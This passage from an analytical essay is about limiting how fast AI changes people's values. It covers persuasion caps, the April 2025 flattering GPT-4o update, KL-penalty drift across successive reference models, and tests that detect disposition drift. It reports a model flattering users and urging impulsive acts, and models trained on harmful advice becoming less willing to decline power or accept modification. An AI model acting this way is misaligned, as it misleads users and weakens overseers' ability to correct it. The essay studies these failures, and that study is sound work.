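Whoever chooses the baseline decides what counts as influence. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant whether to move his mother into a care home, and it says yes. Without the assistant, he would have asked his sister, who thinks the move would be a betrayal. Compared with her advice, the assistant's answer has influenced him a great deal, but if the baseline is a social worker who would also have said yes, it hasn't influenced him at all.

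Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what the inactive system would be in practice, and recommend more caution in areas where this is especially hard. Moral advice seems to be one such area. Even a system that refuses to discuss care homes isn't neutral, because it leaves the man with his sister's opinion.

Companies could at least estimate some baselines with experiments. They could give a random group of users a version of the AI that doesn't offer opinions on moral questions, and survey both groups every few months. If answers typically vary by about 30 points on a 100-point scale, two groups of 10,000 would be enough to measure a difference to within about 0.8 points. This would work well at first, but people in the comparison group have friends and colleagues who use the ordinary version, so their values would gradually change too. If AI moved both groups by 20 points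 along with the rest of society, the experiment would find no influence.

A regulator could avoid needing the baseline by tracking how many values had changed within the settling time, whatever the cause, and asking companies to be more careful when the number got high. The piecemeal condition depends on this total. If a war or an economic collapse had already unsettled half of a society's values, even a little influence from AI could do harm. The disadvantage is that companies would face restrictions because of changes they hadn't caused.

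### What if other persuaders ignore the limit?

A campaign that accepts a limit may lose to one that doesn't. If one side's AI wrote at the speed of a human debater and the other's at full speed, Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the first would move opinion by about 10 points per conversation and the second by about 14. Everyone who accepted a voluntary limit would therefore be under pressure to drop it. A legal limit would help within one country, but foreign governments could ignore it, and so could anyone who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

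A late limit also favours whoever persuaded people before it began. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, proves in a mathematical model that capping an AI system's future influence doesn't undo the influence it has already had. Even if nobody had used AI before the limit, established groups would have an advantage because their values are already common and they don't need to change many minds. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, and a cap would reduce that help.

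A limit on the pace of AI persuasion might work without covering everyone, because persuaders who ignore it would still have to get people's attention. People go to general-purpose chatbots by choice, and a few companies run the most popular ones. Limiting those companies alone would cover a large share of the conversations in which people ask how they should live.

An influence budget for each user would also give AI companies more power. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the firms that build persuasive AI can already influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. To enforce a budget for each user, a company would have to keep an up-to-date estimate of that person's values and how easily they change, which is the information it would need to manipulate that person. Anonymous surveys of random groups would reveal much less about any one person, so a limit on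 the combined effect is safer in this respect too. But outsiders would still need to check the surveys, and no such check would restrain a government that ran the most popular assistant in its country.

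## Should changes in AI behaviour be paced as well?

Limits on persuasion would do little to slow a company that changes the AI system itself. A behavioural update is any change in how a deployed system acts, whether it comes from retraining, new instructions or a new model. A campaign has to persuade people one subject at a time, but an update can change, on the same day, the advice that hundreds of millions of people get about money, illness, marriage and religion, without the system trying to persuade anyone.

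People can ignore the new advice, and Qiu and colleagues found only weak signs in chat data that new versions change what people write about. But an update changes the advice on many subjects at once, all from a single source, so any changes it causes in people are likely to be linked, which makes them much harder to test.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

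OpenAI trains a model by having it write answers, scoring them on several signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when tried separately in the old model, but the update introduced them all at once. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

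OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of the tests measured flattery. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Users' approval was poor evidence because people tend to like being flattered.

By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, probably too short a time for many people to have changed their values.

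The way the fault came to light is less reassuring, because flattery is easy to notice even in a single conversation. If an update made a model slightly less inclined to tell people to look after their parents, each user would see only a few reasonable answers, and it might be months before anyone noticed the change.

Flattery also threatens Neurath's boat, because a flattering model won't tell someone who tries out a new view on it that the view conflicts with their other values. This is a problem even though the model doesn't push a whole society in one direction, since it agrees with whatever each person already thinks.

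### How training limits the size of an update

Developers already have a technical reason to keep a model from changing too much. A model that they train only to score well may learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring. They therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the same model as it was before this stage of training. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training maximises the average, over many questions *x* and answers *y*, of

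*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *r* is the score, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference give to each possible answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it as the sum, over all answers, of *P*(*y*) × log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)), where *P* is the new model and *Q* the reference. It is zero when *P* and *Q* are identical.

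Suppose people ask a model whether a daughter must take in her sick father. The reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. The scoring gives one point for "no" and nothing for "yes", and β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference, is 1. If the new model answered "no" half the time, it would average 0.50 points but incur a penalty of 0.51, which is worse than the reference model's 0.10 points and no penalty. The new model does best by answering "no" 23% of the time, for 0.23 points and a penalty of 0.07. More training against the same reference won't move it past 23%. With β at 0.1, though, it would answer "no" over 99.9% of the time.

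The limit holds only while the reference stays the same. If developers make each new model the reference for the next update, and the scoring goes on favouring "no", the changes add up:

| Update | How often the model says no | Divergence from the previous version | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | | |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
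| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

No update moves the model more than 0.12 from the previous version, but after five updates its usual answer has reversed. A derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) implies that the five updates have the same result as one update with a penalty a fifth as strong. The small country could drift to letting strangers drown in the same way, over six well-tested steps.

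Developers have practical reasons to move the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can come to dominate training until the model hardly improves, and that resetting the reference to a recent version lets it improve again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training failures, warns that resets do less to keep the model close to the original. If the penalty is meant to keep it close, the guide recommends keeping the original as the reference and strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier. Both works are about keeping models capable, and their advice might not apply to moral conduct.

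A small average divergence can also hide a large change on a few questions. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 questions and finds that the model now answers "no" 94% of the time, up from 10%, on ten questions about ageing parents, but hasn't changed on the rest. The average divergence is about 0.002. If the model had instead made the small change from update 1 on every question, the average would be 0.07. The penalty applies to each question, so training will reverse an answer in one update only if the scoring strongly favours the new one. But a company that capped the average would still allow the reversal.

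The penalty also doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "you should" to "you ought to" can be penalised as much as changing it to "you needn't". And since the reference is usually an earlier stage of the same model, the penalty may never measure how far the update is from the version the public was using last month.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

A better method would be to ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare their answers. Kaplan (2026) built such a test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. It has 30 questions about whether a model turns down chances to expand its own resources or role, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings. It also includes 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another AI model labels the answers. Each version answers everything twice,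 and the difference between its two sets of answers shows how much they can vary by chance.

To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan retrained two small models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. Kaplan tested one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, both with and without written reasoning before its answers. The table shows how much less often this model turned down extra resources or influence after training that included harmful answers than after training only on correct advice.

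| Share of harmful medical advice in training | Drop with reasoning on | Drop with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

A company that tested the 75% version only with reasoning on would have found almost nothing. With reasoning on, the model gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and the smallest change the test could detect was about three points. With reasoning off, or with the other model, the smallest detectable change was usually between 6.5 and 11 points.

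An overall score would have been misleading too. In a smaller preliminary run on seven traits, the model's overall score fell by 2.6 points, which could easily have been chance, while its score on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

These results also suggest that companies can't easily update a model one subject at a time, since training a model on medical advice changed how it responded to offers of power. Kaplan cites a stranger case, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and it began to say that AI should enslave humanity. But Kaplan's models were small, the harmful training was deliberate, and the test doesn't cover moral advice. Testing 100 values with 30 questions each would take 3,000 questions, which a model could answer cheaply, but agreeing on the list of values would be much harder.

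In one outside study, commercial chatbots' opinions were fairly steady until a company changed something. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, had five chatbot set-ups rate 40 actions of American presidents, from −5 to 5, twice a day for 30 days. For four of them, ratings 25 days apart differed by about half a point on average, less than the same-day difference between most pairs of different chatbots. The fifth drifted more, mostly because of one change to its service. Vasilyev found three such changes in all, and users could see little or no sign of them.

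New versions can differ far more. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), researchers asked two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to judge the same 24 research papers. The older version accepted 95% and the newer one 21%, and the gap stayed above 40 percentage points when the researchers changed the instructions. A conference that relied on such a model could have very different standards from one year to the next without anyone deciding to change them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that xAI's Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers to a political question. Five months later, Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users.

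Any such measurement goes out of date when the model changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a company can change the model behind a name without any sign that earlier test results no longer apply. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a model's bias in moral judgements halved over seven weeks while the model's name stayed the same. The researchers found no notice of a change.

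### Stages, notice and old versions

If a company released an update in stages, some people would keep the old version while others tried the new one. Fewer people would encounter a fault before anyone found it, and those still getting the old advice could argue with those getting the new. OpenAI's small trial in 2025 was one such stage, but it measured only whether people liked the answers and how much they used the model. To detect changes in values, a company would have to ask people about things like family or honesty, and keep asking for much longer. If it moved a tenth of its users every six months, the release would take five years, as long as the settling time in the 100-value example. No company is likely to accept such a slow release for a whole model.

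Giving advance notice is much easier. OpenAI didn't announce the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations. A woman who read a notice about "improved personality" wouldn't learn that the model now gives different advice about her father. Publishing the old and new versions' answers to a fixed list of moral questions would help more. Few users would read them, but journalists, clergy and other critics could, and they might find conflicts that users would miss.

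Keeping old versions available let OpenAI undo its mistake in about a day. It also lets anyone who doubts the new advice ask the old model the same question, much as Scanlon recommends going back to the point where two people's views diverged. But most people will probably use whatever version the company gives them. Old versions also cost money to run and still have their faults.

A more ambitious idea is to let only one side, people or AI, change at a time. A company would update its model's moral conduct, keep it fixed while people decided whether they agreed, and only then train the next version on their reactions. People could test their changing views against a stable model, and the company would learn what they thought after reflection rather than which answer they liked at first.

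The timing makes this very hard. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and at that pace it would make 25 within a settling time of five years. People will also keep changing their minds while a company revises its model, and other companies' models would change too. A more modest version seems feasible, in which a company keeps its model's answers to moral questions as steady as it can while improving the model's coding or mathematics. The company would need something like Kaplan's test to check whether this had worked.

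Published comparisons and access to old versions seem the best place to start, because they help people test a change without delaying it. Long waits make more sense for the rare update meant to change a model's moral advice.

### When waiting does harm

If a law had required a month's notice before any behavioural update, OpenAI would have had to leave the flattering model in place until late May while it encouraged some users to act on their anger. An exemption for restoring a recent version would solve that case, but some faults are in every version. If a company finds that its model has always told people with bipolar disorder to stop taking lithium once they feel well, it should correct the model that day.

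Exempting all repairs would leave a large loophole, because a company could call almost any change a repair. A better test might be whether the company has changed the standard it uses to judge its models. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery, so the company could judge the repair by a standard that had stayed in place, as the piecemeal condition requires. If OpenAI rewrote the document so that its models no longer encouraged people to care for their parents, it would be changing the standard as well as the models' behaviour, and the case for making it wait would be stronger.

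This distinction depends on documents that companies write themselves, often in vague terms. Like a cap on value changes, it would delay good changes along with bad ones. An urgent repair can also have side effects, as training on a narrow subject did in Kaplan's experiments. A company could make the repair at once and run the full set of comparisons afterwards. Where new instructions are enough, the company can withdraw them more easily than it can undo retraining.

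### Proposals to slow AI progress

The best-known proposals of 2026 about the pace of AI mainly concern how capable the systems become, not how their conduct changes. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They worried that AI would soon automate AI research and that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. In the full text, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

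Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause but proposes laws that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

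These measures could slow changes in values indirectly. If new models came out less often, people would have longer to get used to each one, and researchers would have longer to test it. Slower progress might also delay AI systems that are much more persuasive than today's.

But making a company wait before it uses one model to help build another doesn't stop it from changing how its existing chatbot answers questions about marriage or old age. The five updates to GPT-4o all changed a model that was already in use, and a company could make as many under Amodei's rule. Even if the rule did delay a new model, the 90-day wait would be only about a twentieth of the settling time in the 100-value example.
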